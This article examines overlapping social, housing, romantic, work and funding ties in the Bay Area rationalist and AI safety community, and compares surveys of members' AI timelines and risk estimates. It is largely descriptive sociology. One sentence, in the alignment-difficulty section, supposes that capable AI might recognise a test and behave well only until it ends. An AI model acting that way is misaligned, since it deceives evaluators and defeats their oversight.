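# Overlapping social ties and shared beliefs in the Bay Area rationalist and AI safety community

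## Who are the people, and what is a multiplex tie?

The Bay Area rationalist and AI safety community is a loose set of overlapping groups centred in Berkeley and San Francisco. It includes rationalists, who try to reason with fewer of the usual human biases; effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers; and the researchers, funders and policy staff who work on the dangers of advanced AI. Many members share houses, offices, friends, partners and sources of money. Both members and outsiders have wondered whether these ties are related to members' opinions about AI. If a hundred researchers expect AI to transform the world within a few years, their agreement is stronger evidence if they each reached that view independently than if ninety of them adopted it from the other ten.

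### How the community formed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer without a university post, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Modern work on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, grew out of his writing, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the field's distance from universities. He reached a wider audience through blogs, where he wrote a long series of essays on reasoning between 2006 and 2009, now known as the Sequences. In 2009 he created LessWrong, the forum that became the movement's meeting place. He then wrote a novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The Wikipedia article *Rationalist community* cites a 2013 survey in which a quarter of LessWrong readers had found the site through that story, so a large share of the early members had read the same author before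 they met each other.

The Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of MIRI, later taught the essays' techniques in person at workshops in Berkeley. Some chapters of the Harry Potter story included requests for donations to the center. Community members also moved to the area and set up group houses.

Effective altruism began separately, around philosophers such as Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and took its name in 2011. Its early followers gave mostly to malaria nets and deworming. As the movement turned to threats to humanity's long-term future, its donors became the main source of money for AI safety. The largest is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. By Transformer's count, it gave more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025. Transformer's article criticizes the community, and discloses that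 Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

The AI companies were the last big addition. Starting in the early 2010s, people who wanted to build very capable AI for humanity's benefit found jobs at DeepMind, later at OpenAI, and from 2021 at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. Universities offered far fewer opportunities. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written the field off as "very fringe". For close to a decade, a small group worked on the problem mostly alone and built its own training programmes, forums and ways of publishing. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, still admits authors only once existing members trust their work, even if they already have a job in alignment. Many newcomers are now arriving, and applications to MATS, a programme that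 pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

The community has no exact border. Some rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists, and some effective altruists want nothing to do with rationalism. Others call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "EA-adjacent". Many AI safety researchers belong to neither movement, and London has its own large AI safety cluster. Any estimate of how much members' social ties overlap, or how much members agree, therefore depends partly on who is counted as a member.

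### Ties, layers and multiplex ties

Nora and Felix, two invented people, rent rooms in the same house in Berkeley and work for the same small alignment non-profit. Nora also has a grant for her own project from a fund that relies on Felix's advice about which applications to accept.

A tie is a relationship between two people, such as friendship, shared housing, employment or funding. Nora and Felix have three. A layer is the network that all ties of one kind form: the housing layer joins every pair of people who share a home, and the funding layer joins every grantee to the people who decide on the grant. A multiplex tie is a connection between two people that exists in more than one layer. Network researchers write this with a number for each pair and each layer. In the notation of Chandrasekhar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplexing in Networks and Diffusion*, $g_{ij}^{\ell}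 = 1$ if persons $i$ and $j$ have a tie in layer $\ell$, and $0$ if they do not. Adding up over the layers gives

$$m_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} g_{ij}^{\ell},$$

and the tie is multiplex when $m_{ij}$ is 2 or more. For Nora and Felix it is 3. For Nora and a colleague whom she sees only at work it is 1.

The sum leaves out several things, most importantly the direction of a tie. Felix's advice can end Nora's grant, but nothing Nora does can end his. Chandrasekhar and colleagues studied lending between households in Indian villages and, for most purposes, recorded a tie if either household reported one. That seems reasonable where neighbours lend rice and kerosene both ways, but the same rule applied to grants would leave out the fact that one person has power over the other.

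Layers can also overlap unevenly. *Multiplex Networks Provide Structural Pathways for Social Contagion in Rural Social Networks* (2025) describes a hypothetical network in which every family tie is also a tie between people who discuss private matters. News that travels along family ties would then reach only people whom private talk would also reach, but private talk could reach people whom family ties would not. Similarly, if all housemates in Berkeley were already friends, the housing layer would add many hours of conversation between them but no new pairs to the network.

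Two people who share a label or a city don't necessarily have a tie. In 143 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, Chandrasekhar and colleagues found that most kinds of relationship, such as visiting and lending, went together, with correlations above 0.5 for most pairs. But belonging to the same subcaste or living close by was almost uncorrelated with who visited, advised or lent to whom. A community that people join on purpose, like the one in Berkeley, may behave differently. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that two people know each other because both are effective altruists in San Francisco.

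### Where the idea comes from

The German sociologist Georg Simmel devoted a chapter of *Soziologie* (1908) to how social circles intersect. The English adaptation, *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, describes people as at first belonging wholly to their village. Modern people belong to many associations, which cut across family and neighbourhood and each involve only part of the person. In Simmel's account, modern people therefore meet different people in different circles. When the same people share several circles, the ties between them are multiplex. Nora and Felix's world somewhat resembles the village in this way, although its members chose to move there.

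The word goes back to the anthropologist Max Gluckman and his 1955 work on the Lozi, a people of what is now Zambia. *Representing Multilayer Social Networks* (2016), a textbook chapter, gives his definition of multiplexity as being connected through "multiple interdependent social ties". "Interdependent" means that what happens in one tie affects the others. If Felix advises against renewing Nora's grant, it changes how they get along at breakfast the next morning. Researchers had drawn such networks even earlier. *Multilayer Networks* (2013), a long review by Kivelä, Arenas and colleagues, mentions diagrams from the 1930s that show six kinds of interaction among 14 people in a factory's bank-wiring room. In 1979 Lois Verbrugge applied the term to friendship in a *Social Forces* article, "Multiplexity in Adult Friendships".

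Multiplex ties are common, and not suspect in themselves. *Competing Loyalties, & Cross Cutting Ties* (2006), a teaching essay from the University of California San Diego, contrasts them with simplex relationships, in which two people deal with each other in only one role, such as shopper and shopkeeper. Simplex relationships are rare across cultures, and in most small-scale societies nearly everyone is related to everyone else in several ways. Multiplex ties do make motives harder to read. In the essay's example, a Tokyo industrialist appoints his nephew to run the Paris branch, and people suspect favouritism even if the nephew is a genius. Felix is in the same position when he recommends Nora's project, however good it is. According to *Social Networks in the Work-Nonwork Borderland*, research has found inconsistent results on whether relationships that span work and private life enrich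 or deplete the people involved.

Surveys tend to miss such ties. *The framily plan* points out that when a respondent describes someone as both a friend and a relative, researchers usually record only that the person is a relative. A survey of AI safety staff coded this way would list Felix only as Nora's colleague.

### The three questions on which views might converge

A person's timelines are their forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Nora might give even odds that AI systems will do AI research without human help by 2030. The level matters as much as the date. If Felix also says 2030 but means the year when machines can do every job, he and Nora disagree widely despite naming the same year. A full forecast also gives probabilities for a range of dates, so people with the same median date may differ greatly on how likely AI is to reach that level within two years.

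Alignment difficulty is how hard a person thinks it is to make very capable AI do what its developers intend. Nora thinks steady improvements to today's training methods will probably be enough. Felix expects those methods to fail once a system is clever enough to recognise a test and behave well until the test ends.

Strategy is a person's view of what should be done. Friends in the community disagree about whether to work inside an AI company, do research outside the companies or campaign to slow development. Nora would take a job at an AI company because she wants careful people involved in training its models. Felix would rather see development slow down. Unlike the other two, strategy rests partly on values, so two people with identical forecasts can still want different things. It also depends on the forecasts. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research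 Center, gave Transformer the example of someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years and so feels there is no time to stand around writing papers.

### What "moving together" can mean

The variable $x_i^k(t)$ represents person $i$'s view on question $k$ at time $t$ as a number, such as the year in which they expect AI to automate AI research. Three separate patterns could lead an observer to say that the community's views move together.

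Agreement across people means that the gap between two people's views on an issue, $|x_i^k - x_j^k|$, is smaller, on average, for pairs with a tie than for pairs without one. Correlation across issues means that a person's view on one question helps predict their view on another, so people in the group with a higher $x_i^k$ also tend to have a higher $x_i^l$. Change at the same time means that when one person's view shifts between $t$ and $t+1$, other people's views tend to shift in the same direction over the same months.

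Each of these patterns can occur without the others, and they are evidence of different things. Views on different issues can be strongly correlated among people who have never met, because one view supports another. Someone who thinks very capable AI is three years away, for example, expects less time to solve alignment and so has more reason to want a slowdown. Members of a house can agree without having changed their views together, if they all held the same view when they moved in. Views can also shift together without social ties, as when a startling new AI model changes forecasts in Berkeley and Beijing in the same week. It would be stronger evidence that social ties matter if connected people revised their views sooner, or further, than unconnected people who had read the same news.

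Any agreement among these people has three possible explanations. Selection, which sociologists also call homophily, means that people who already agree form ties with each other or move to the same place. Social influence means that a tie changes what one of the two people believes or says. Shared evidence means that people reach similar conclusions because they have seen the same facts and arguments, and would have done so without the tie.

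One person's history can contain all of these. Nora moved to Berkeley because essays on LessWrong had already persuaded her. A year of arguing with Felix over dinner made her more worried, and testing a new model at work shortened her timelines, as it did for testers elsewhere. The dinners are hard to classify. If Felix gave her a good argument, she changed her mind because of both the tie and the evidence. If she was just tired of disagreeing with him every evening, she changed it because of the tie alone. An outside observer would see the same revised forecast in both cases.

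Forecasters have terms for part of this difference. An independent impression is what a person would conclude from the arguments alone. Deference is adopting or moving towards another person's estimate because of who holds it. Suppose Felix's own reading of the arguments points to 2040, but his housemates and manager all say 2030, so he says 2034. That may be sensible, since they may know things he does not. But anyone who treats his 2034 as new support for an early date counts his housemates' and manager's views twice.

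Research on how views spread, including the work of Chandrasekhar and colleagues, distinguishes simple from complex contagion. In simple contagion, a single exposure is enough, as when one housemate mentions that a company has released a new model. Complex contagion needs several reinforcing exposures, and a contested belief, such as the belief that alignment will fail by default, plausibly spreads this way. Multiplex ties make it unclear how to count those exposures. Hearing the same claim from Felix at breakfast, in a meeting and in his comments on a grant application could count as three exposures or as one, a question that doesn't arise in a network with only one layer.

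The effective number of opinions is the number of fully independent estimates that would carry as much information as a group's partly dependent ones. For ten people, it is ten if each reached a forecast alone and one if nine of them copied the tenth. For a real group of housemates, colleagues and grantees, it will fall somewhere in between.

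## How far do home, friendship, romance and work overlap?

It is hard to say how many real pairs of people in the Bay Area community have as many ties as Nora and Felix, because there is less evidence about more private ties. Offices have keycard logs and publish the names of organisations they host. Magazine profiles and guides for newcomers mention group houses. There is little evidence about friendship and romance except what visitors and journalists happened to notice.

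### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, kept a shared office in downtown Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023 for rationalists, effective altruists and people working on threats to humanity's survival. Its staff counted how many different people used a keycard each week in 2022. Members often brought guests, who had no keycards, and the staff thought that including them would raise the total by 30 to 50%. They estimated that 500 to 600 people used the office over its lifetime, including 200 to 300 who don't appear in the keycard data, which leaves about 300 who do.

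Far fewer people came regularly. In a guide for newcomers from the summer of 2022, ES and Vaidehi, two members of the local effective altruism group, wrote that about 40 people came in a given week, out of about 140 with access. Most of the 780 possible pairs among 40 people had probably at least talked over lunch, while most of the almost 180,000 pairs among 600 people can never have met.

Even so, 600 is a lot for this field. *Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), a New Yorker article about the community, put the number of people working full time to prevent an AI catastrophe at a few hundred. The two figures don't cover the same people, since the office's users included community organisers, summer visitors and party guests. But a good part of the field may well have passed through the office.

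Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. With staff time worth perhaps $75,000 a year, the total comes to about $1.4 million a year. The staff thought they had paid about one and a half times the necessary rent because they had started in a WeWork to open within three weeks. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR, which does technical AI safety research; AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the technology's future; and Encultured, a start-up. Trainees from the MATS programme came for about ten weeks at a time.

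The office staff admitted people whose work on existential risk they respected, and also people in good standing in effective altruism. One sign of good standing was major funding from Open Philanthropy or from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that gave heavily to the movement until its collapse in November 2022. By early 2023 good standing had become the main criterion, so funding partly determined who got a desk. But one of the organisers regularly tried to welcome people with few connections, such as the first effective altruist from a particular country.

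Sharing the office didn't necessarily make people close. When the staff shut it, partly because they had come to doubt the movement it served, one of them wrote that members had not invested much in each other, and that few new projects had come out of the space except between people who already had a long history. A former trainee disagreed about the office's value, and felt that talking to so many alignment researchers there had more than tripled how fast they learned. Both accounts are impressions. But, as with neighbours in the Karnataka villages, it would be a mistake to assume that two people have a meaningful tie just because they have desks in the same building.

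### The shared spaces that exist now

In *Lightcone Infrastructure*, an appeal for donations, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, writes that the format of Lightcone's office heavily influenced two others in Berkeley, Constellation and FAR Labs. Both are still open.

Constellation was already open in 2022, when Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit with about 30 staff, ran it. It mainly hosted organisations rather than individuals. ES and Vaidehi's list includes two funders, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, alongside MIRI, the Alignment Research Center, AI Impacts and staff from Lightcone. People who decided on grants therefore worked in the same building as people whose organisations might apply for them.

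An independent non-profit now runs Constellation. In a job advertisement, *Program Coordinator (UX)*, Constellation reports hosting over 200 people a week from dozens of organisations, and hundreds more researchers on shorter visits each year. In another advertisement it gives "over 100", so the figure is rough. Constellation offers its staff lunch and dinner every weekday, so the people who work there can eat together twice a day. Its home page quotes Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, as saying that every lunch there leads to rich discussions about AI's future. Organisations choose flattering quotations for their home pages, but this one is still evidence that people with different employers talk about the future of AI over the same meals.

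Constellation's staff also connect employers to each other. It lists an interim chief executive who previously worked at Coefficient Giving, and a team that supports fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Constellation's own Astra Fellowship.

FAR, now called FAR.AI, had to leave when Lightcone closed its office, and now runs its own co-working space, FAR.Labs, also in downtown Berkeley. According to FAR.AI's *Supporting innovation in trustworthy & secure AI*, the space serves lunch and dinner every day, holds seminars and social gatherings, and lets visitors stay free for up to four weeks. FAR.AI also awards research grants with money from Coefficient Giving, and for now considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. That rule favours people the experts already know. However, the four current grants are for researchers at universities in Berkeley, Santa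 Barbara, Maryland and Zurich, so most of these grantees don't work alongside FAR.AI's staff.

Lighthaven, which Lightcone opened in 2023, is a campus of seven buildings with bedrooms. Lightcone rents it out for conferences and residential programmes, and some collaborators work there every day. In *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, Lightcone quoted about $100 to $250 per person per day. Philippon's short LessWrong entry lists MATS, the LessOnline conference and Manifest among its events. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reports more than 35 programmes and large events in a year, with many thousands of attendees. Most of them presumably stayed for a few days and made some new acquaintances. People in residential programmes, however, sleep, eat and work on one site, so for a few weeks they live and work with the same people.

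### Group houses

According to ES and Vaidehi, members generally live in group houses or flats of three to nine people, which often have rooms free for short stays. In 2022 a private room within a 15-minute walk of the two offices cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, and a place in a shared bedroom cost $900 to $1,200. At those prices most young people in Berkeley would need housemates regardless of their beliefs about AI. The community has more influence over who those housemates are, because members advertise rooms, and sometimes free couches, in Facebook groups. Two houses, the Lodge and the Burrow, also held monthly dinners for the local effective altruism group, and others threw parties. Group houses therefore create strong ties among residents and weaker ones among guests.

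Marantz writes that members of the scene find one another online and often end up in group houses, where they sometimes raise and home-school their children together. He describes an early house in Santa Clara with about fifteen residents, part of the circle that became MIRI. He also describes a small research non-profit whose two founders were a couple at the time, and whose early employees included two of their six housemates. Open Philanthropy disclosed housing and romantic ties when it announced a grant to OpenAI in 2017.

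Cases like these show that such households exist and that some of them played a part in founding or funding organisations. They don't show how common such households are, because journalists are more likely to write about the house where the founders lived than about a researcher who rents a studio in Oakland. The best evidence of how common group houses are is still the word "generally" in a guide by two residents.

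### Friends and parties

The closest thing to a figure on friendship comes from a visitor who had travelled to Berkeley for work, never for more than about six weeks at a time. At almost all the social events the visitor attended, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the visitor's own office, and at any given moment more than a quarter of the people there were talking about AI or effective altruism. The visitor had not found this in Boston, Oxford or Washington, where they had also done related full-time work.

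The estimate is probably too high for long-term residents, because people on short work trips hear about parties from colleagues and so go to the same ones. The visitor also allowed for this, and expected to try to keep some time free of AI and effective altruism if they ever lived there permanently. But they thought it fairly common for people who move to the Bay Area for AI safety to find that it takes over the rest of their lives unless they make a conscious effort to prevent that. The contrast between cities rests on one person's memory of four places, but it is better evidence than the estimate of a quarter, because a newcomer to Boston or Oxford would also depend on colleagues for invitations.

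Other accounts support the idea that people get invitations through work. In February 2023 a writer interviewed people in Berkeley about social pressure and published their stories under invented names. One newcomer happened to talk to an established professional, who invited them to an after-hours office party, a kind of event they had not known existed. There they talked to several prominent alignment researchers and gained perspectives that might help with their own research.

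Friendships also cross workplaces. Marantz attended a dinner for six at a researcher's flat in West Berkeley. The other guests were a cryptographer who worked on Android, an expert on quantum computing, a former OpenAI researcher and the head of an institute that studies forecasting. The cryptographer and the host had known each other for years "as part of the scene". Nobody seems to have been there because of a shared employer. If most friendships in the community were like these, they would connect organisations that work ties do not, and there would be fewer multiplex ties than the visitor's parties suggest.

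The best-known description of the overlap comes from Transformer's article on insularity. Its reporter wrote that it would be hard to find a Bay Area AI safety researcher without a handful of close friends, coworkers and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. This is a journalist's description rather than a count. Anyone who shares an office has coworkers there, so a researcher with five colleagues but no friends or partner in the field would arguably fit it. To measure the overlap, one would need to know how often the friend, the coworker and the lover are the same person, and the reporter gives no figure for that. Elsewhere in the article, the reporter writes more cautiously that researchers "sometimes" live with, date and spend time online with only each other, especially in rationalist and effective altruist circles.

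### Partners

ES and Vaidehi write that many members of the community are polyamorous, but they don't estimate how many. Polyamorous people have more than one romantic relationship at a time, with everyone's knowledge. These relationships can form a chain through a whole social circle, connecting people who have never shared an employer or a house. If everyone had at most one partner, romantic ties would only form separate pairs.

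Many members also used a website called Reciprocity. Users tick which of their Facebook friends they would like to date or be friends with, and learn of the other person's choice only if it matches. Because two people must already be Facebook friends to find each other there, a relationship that starts on the site adds a romantic tie to an existing acquaintance.

Dating within one's profession is not unique to AI safety. Transformer's reporter points out that academics date each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the trouble couples have finding jobs at the same university. The article gives no figures for either group, so it doesn't establish whether AI safety researchers date each other more than academics do, but the comparison does show that a high rate would not be strange.

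Academic couples often have to choose between living together and taking the better job, because a city may have only one suitable university. In Berkeley and San Francisco, many AI safety employers are within a few miles of each other, so both partners can find work in the field without moving. Romantic ties may therefore be more likely to join two organisations, or an organisation and its funder, than they would be in a field spread over many towns. A historian's partner in the chemistry department is unlikely ever to review the historian's grant application. AI safety has few funders and few senior reviewers, so a researcher's partner is more likely to work for, or alongside, someone who will review the researcher's application.

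### The core and everyone else

Some people probably live, work, socialise and date within the community. A person who rents a room in a group house, eats lunch and dinner at Constellation and dates someone at another safety organisation could go a week without a long conversation with anyone outside the field. Fang (a pseudonym), another person interviewed in 2023, had built most of their social and professional life inside effective altruism and was looking for friends elsewhere.

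Many others have few such ties. ES and Vaidehi describe San Francisco's community as overlapping with Berkeley's but distinct, with fewer rationalists, less focus on AI and more professionals. They warn that Berkeley can be difficult for newcomers who don't know anyone, and that both offices open in 2022 were selective and didn't always explain rejections clearly. Trainees stay for only a few months, and an academic with a grant may visit once a year. Having a desk at Constellation doesn't by itself place someone in the core. Its staff include people who came from Tesla, DreamWorks and a career in Bay Area restaurants, as well as veterans of effective altruist organisations.

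An average would hide this difference. If 50 researchers had ten multiplex ties each and another 450 had none, the mean would be one tie per person, even though nobody had exactly one. The accounts above probably also overstate how typical the core is, because journalists and visitors go to the dinners and parties and write about the people they meet there. They are much less likely to write about someone who commutes to a safety job at an AI company and goes home to a family in San Jose.

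### What a survey would ask

None of these accounts reports a survey of who lives with, works with, dates or funds whom. Such a survey would start with a fixed list of people, such as everyone who had published on AI safety or held an AI safety job in the Bay Area in the past two years, because recruiting at parties would mostly reach the community's core. Each participant would then mark every kind of tie they had with each person on the list, so that the same person could be recorded as both a housemate and a colleague.

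| Layer | Question | Reason for asking it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | With whom have you shared a home, and between which dates? | Dates show whether housemates knew each other, or agreed, before moving in |
| Work | Who has the same employer as you, and who works in the same building at least weekly? | Keeps a shared office apart from a shared boss |
| Friendship | With whom would you discuss a serious personal problem? | "Friend" can mean anyone from a confidant to a face at parties |
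| Romance | Who on the list is a current or former partner? (optional) | A past relationship can still affect how two people treat each other |
| Funding | Whose grant or job application have you advised on, and who has advised on yours? | Records which of the two has power over the other |

The raw number of multiplex ties would need a benchmark, because some overlap happens by chance. If $P$ is the number of possible pairs, $H$ the number of pairs who share a home and $W$ the number who share an employer, then people who chose their housing without regard to their employer would produce about

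$$E = \frac{H \times W}{P}$$

pairs who share both. Take 300 people who live in 60 houses of five and work for ten organisations of 30 people each. There are 44,850 possible pairs, of which 600 share a house and 4,350 an employer, so chance alone would give about 58 pairs of housemates who are also colleagues. If the survey found 200, home and work would overlap about three and a half times as much as chance predicts. The same questions put to AI safety researchers in London, or to a large university department, would show whether that was unusual for a specialised profession.

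Privacy would be the main obstacle. Removing names would not protect people in a community this small, because someone who lives with two colleagues and dates a grantmaker would be easy to recognise from those ties alone. The researchers could probably publish only totals, and they would have to persuade people to reveal their relationships to someone they may well know socially.

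## Do members' views on timelines, difficulty and strategy move together?

A survey of members' ties, like the one outlined above, would test this directly if it also asked for their forecasts. Existing surveys ask about opinions but don't map ties between respondents. Two older ones come closest. One in 2021 let respondents give their employer, and one in 2022 asked them to name the people whose forecasts they relied on. None of the existing surveys tracked the same people over time, so they can't show whether connected members change their minds in the same months.

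### Whose forecasts do people rely on?

In October 2022 two researchers asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Ninety-one people answered. Respondents could name themselves to show that they relied on their own independent impression.

The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, who had written a long report on when AI might transform the world. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center; Eliezer Yudkowsky; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Respondents named each of these four about twice as often as anyone ranked lower. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, and the AI Impacts surveys got fewer mentions than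 one commenter had expected. The ranking changed little when the researchers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

The researchers also grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one group and labelled it "Open Philanthropy", while admitting that it could have had many other names. So three of the five people respondents named most often, apart from themselves, reasoned about timelines in related ways.

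That is good evidence that many people relied on a few sources, but weaker evidence that they agreed, because those sources disagreed with each other. One respondent recalled Cotra's estimate as 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's as five to seven years, so people who relied on one could have differed from people who relied on the other by more than a decade.

The same respondent gave the clearest account of how such numbers spread. They thought they might have listed their own view on the form, but could not remember. On reflection, they said this view came partly from "hanging around a group of people and picking up their beliefs". They thought Cotra's and Kokotajlo's numbers had affected their forecast a great deal, though they would have given both less weight if they had been encountering them for the first time. This is one person's account, but it shows that an answer of "myself" on the form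 could conceal deference to others. Another commenter suspected that respondents might claim a view of their own because it sounds impressive, even on an anonymous form.

The survey has other limits. Anyone who saw the forum post could answer, so the 91 respondents may not resemble other forum users, let alone people who work on AI safety. The form asked only for a ranking, so someone who relied almost entirely on their own reasoning could give the same three names as someone who weighted all three equally. The researchers noted that respondents may have differed in how they distinguished deference from an independent impression. The published results do not separate people in Berkeley from readers elsewhere, so they can't show whether living among other members makes people defer more.

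### Estimates of risk by employer

In May 2021 a MIRI researcher sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended.

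The question about intentions is the closer of the two to measuring alignment difficulty, but some respondents gave a higher number because they thought companies might ignore a technical solution even if researchers found one. A person could therefore think alignment is fairly easy and still answer 50%.

The median answer was 20% for the risk from too little research and 30% for the risk from AI not doing what its deployers intended. One person put both risks at about 2%, and another put them at 98% and 96%. Answers to the question about intentions differed sharply by employer.

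| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All named employers except MIRI (22 people) | 28% | 26% |
| No employer named (17 people) | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone (44 people) | 40% | 30% |

In this small sample, people seem to have agreed more with their colleagues than with people at other organisations nearby. MIRI in Berkeley and OpenAI in San Francisco are both in the Bay Area, but the average answer from MIRI's staff was almost four times that from OpenAI's, which suggests that living in the same area isn't enough to bring people's views together. At the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, at least five people gave answers of roughly 10 to 15%, although a sixth gave 40%.

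Five people is a very small sample, and MIRI may have hired people who already thought the risk was high. Respondents also knew that the researcher worked at MIRI and was himself worried, which could have pushed answers up. He checked whether his colleagues had replied unusually often and found a small difference. They made up about 15% of the people he invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer.

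He had also predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. He made the prediction after discussing it with a researcher he trusted outside MIRI. In the survey, 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but the result also suggested that he, a well-connected insider, had overestimated at the time how many people shared his view.

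Another survey in the same year produced much lower numbers. It covered researchers at many of the same organisations, and at several others, and its question was about the chance of any existential catastrophe due to AI. Including deliberate misuse should have raised the estimates, but the 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. Respondents also had to pick from a list with fourteen values below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. It would be hard to say from these two surveys what "the community" thought in 2021, because the results depended on how many MIRI staff took part and which answers the form offered.

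### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The most recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small annual gathering of leaders in the field that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) gives the answers of 59 people.

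The attendees gave fairly similar dates. The median was 2033, the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave a year later than 2045. Their risk estimates varied widely. The median was 25%, but the middle half ran from 14% to 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%. These answers suggest that the attendees expect similar technology at similar times but disagree about what it will do.

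Attendees may have given similar timelines partly because of who was invited. One commenter wrote that the organisers had selected heavily for views common at Constellation and at Trajan House, an office for effective altruists in Oxford. He also objected that they had recommended memos by central figures and then polled the people who had read them. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people concerned about it, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. Another commenter noted that people who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders. These objections apply more to timelines than to risk, on which answers varied widely despite the selection.

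The organisers didn't break the answers down by employer or city. The 2024 census of LessWrong users, with 279 respondents, asked for country and profession but not for city or employer. About half lived in the United States. The 201 people who estimated when the "Singularity" would occur gave a median of 2040, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2032 to 2060, a much wider spread than among the Summit's attendees. Part of the difference is probably real, since anyone who reads the site could take the census, but respondents could also take "Singularity" to mean different events.

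The census did ask about some ties. Of 268 people, 34 had found a job or an employee through the community, and 24 of 267 had been in a relationship with someone they met through it. A researcher could check whether these people's forecasts are more alike than other respondents'. However, the answers don't identify which respondents had ties to each other, so the comparison would only show whether involvement in the community is associated with a particular view.

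### The gap between the community and outside forecasters

The AI Futures Project, a Berkeley non-profit that Kokotajlo now leads, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years. Its forecasters are less certain than that title suggests. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly everything) by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165. Each range reflects one person's uncertainty, so it can't be compared with the spread of median dates among 59 people.

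A larger group forecast 2025 AI progress in an online exercise. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the 421 forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Most had heard of the exercise through a newsletter or on X, so they already followed AI closely, wherever they lived. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which invited people to repeat the exercise, also described the 2025 group's timelines as fairly aggressive. The group's combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

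Outside researchers have given much later dates. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. In a later analysis of their answers, the median expert gave a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. AI Impacts had an office among the rationalists in Berkeley, but the researchers it surveyed came from across the field.

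Estimates of risk show a similar gap. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The 11 concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. They put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is little evidence of what typical members of either group believe. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which tested whether the public debate represents their opinions. Karanam, a member of the team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests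 they are not concerned about that threat.

The dates are hard to compare because each group forecast a different event.

| Who | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | AI can do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people | Median date for even odds: 2033 |
| Online forecasters, 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Half expect it by 2030 |
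| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do all tasks or occupations | Median expert: 20% by 2048, 80% by 2103 |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Superintelligence | 10% by 2027, 90% by 2195 |

A system that can do 90% of jobs may still be unable to do the rest, and the work of barbers and builders would probably be among the last to be automated. Several Summit attendees said they gave later dates because of physical work, and one would have named a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. The attendees also forecast when automation would be possible, which could be long before employers adopt it. Small changes in wording can also greatly change forecasts. In another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. Asking for odds of "1 in X" changed the estimate by a factor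 of 750,000.

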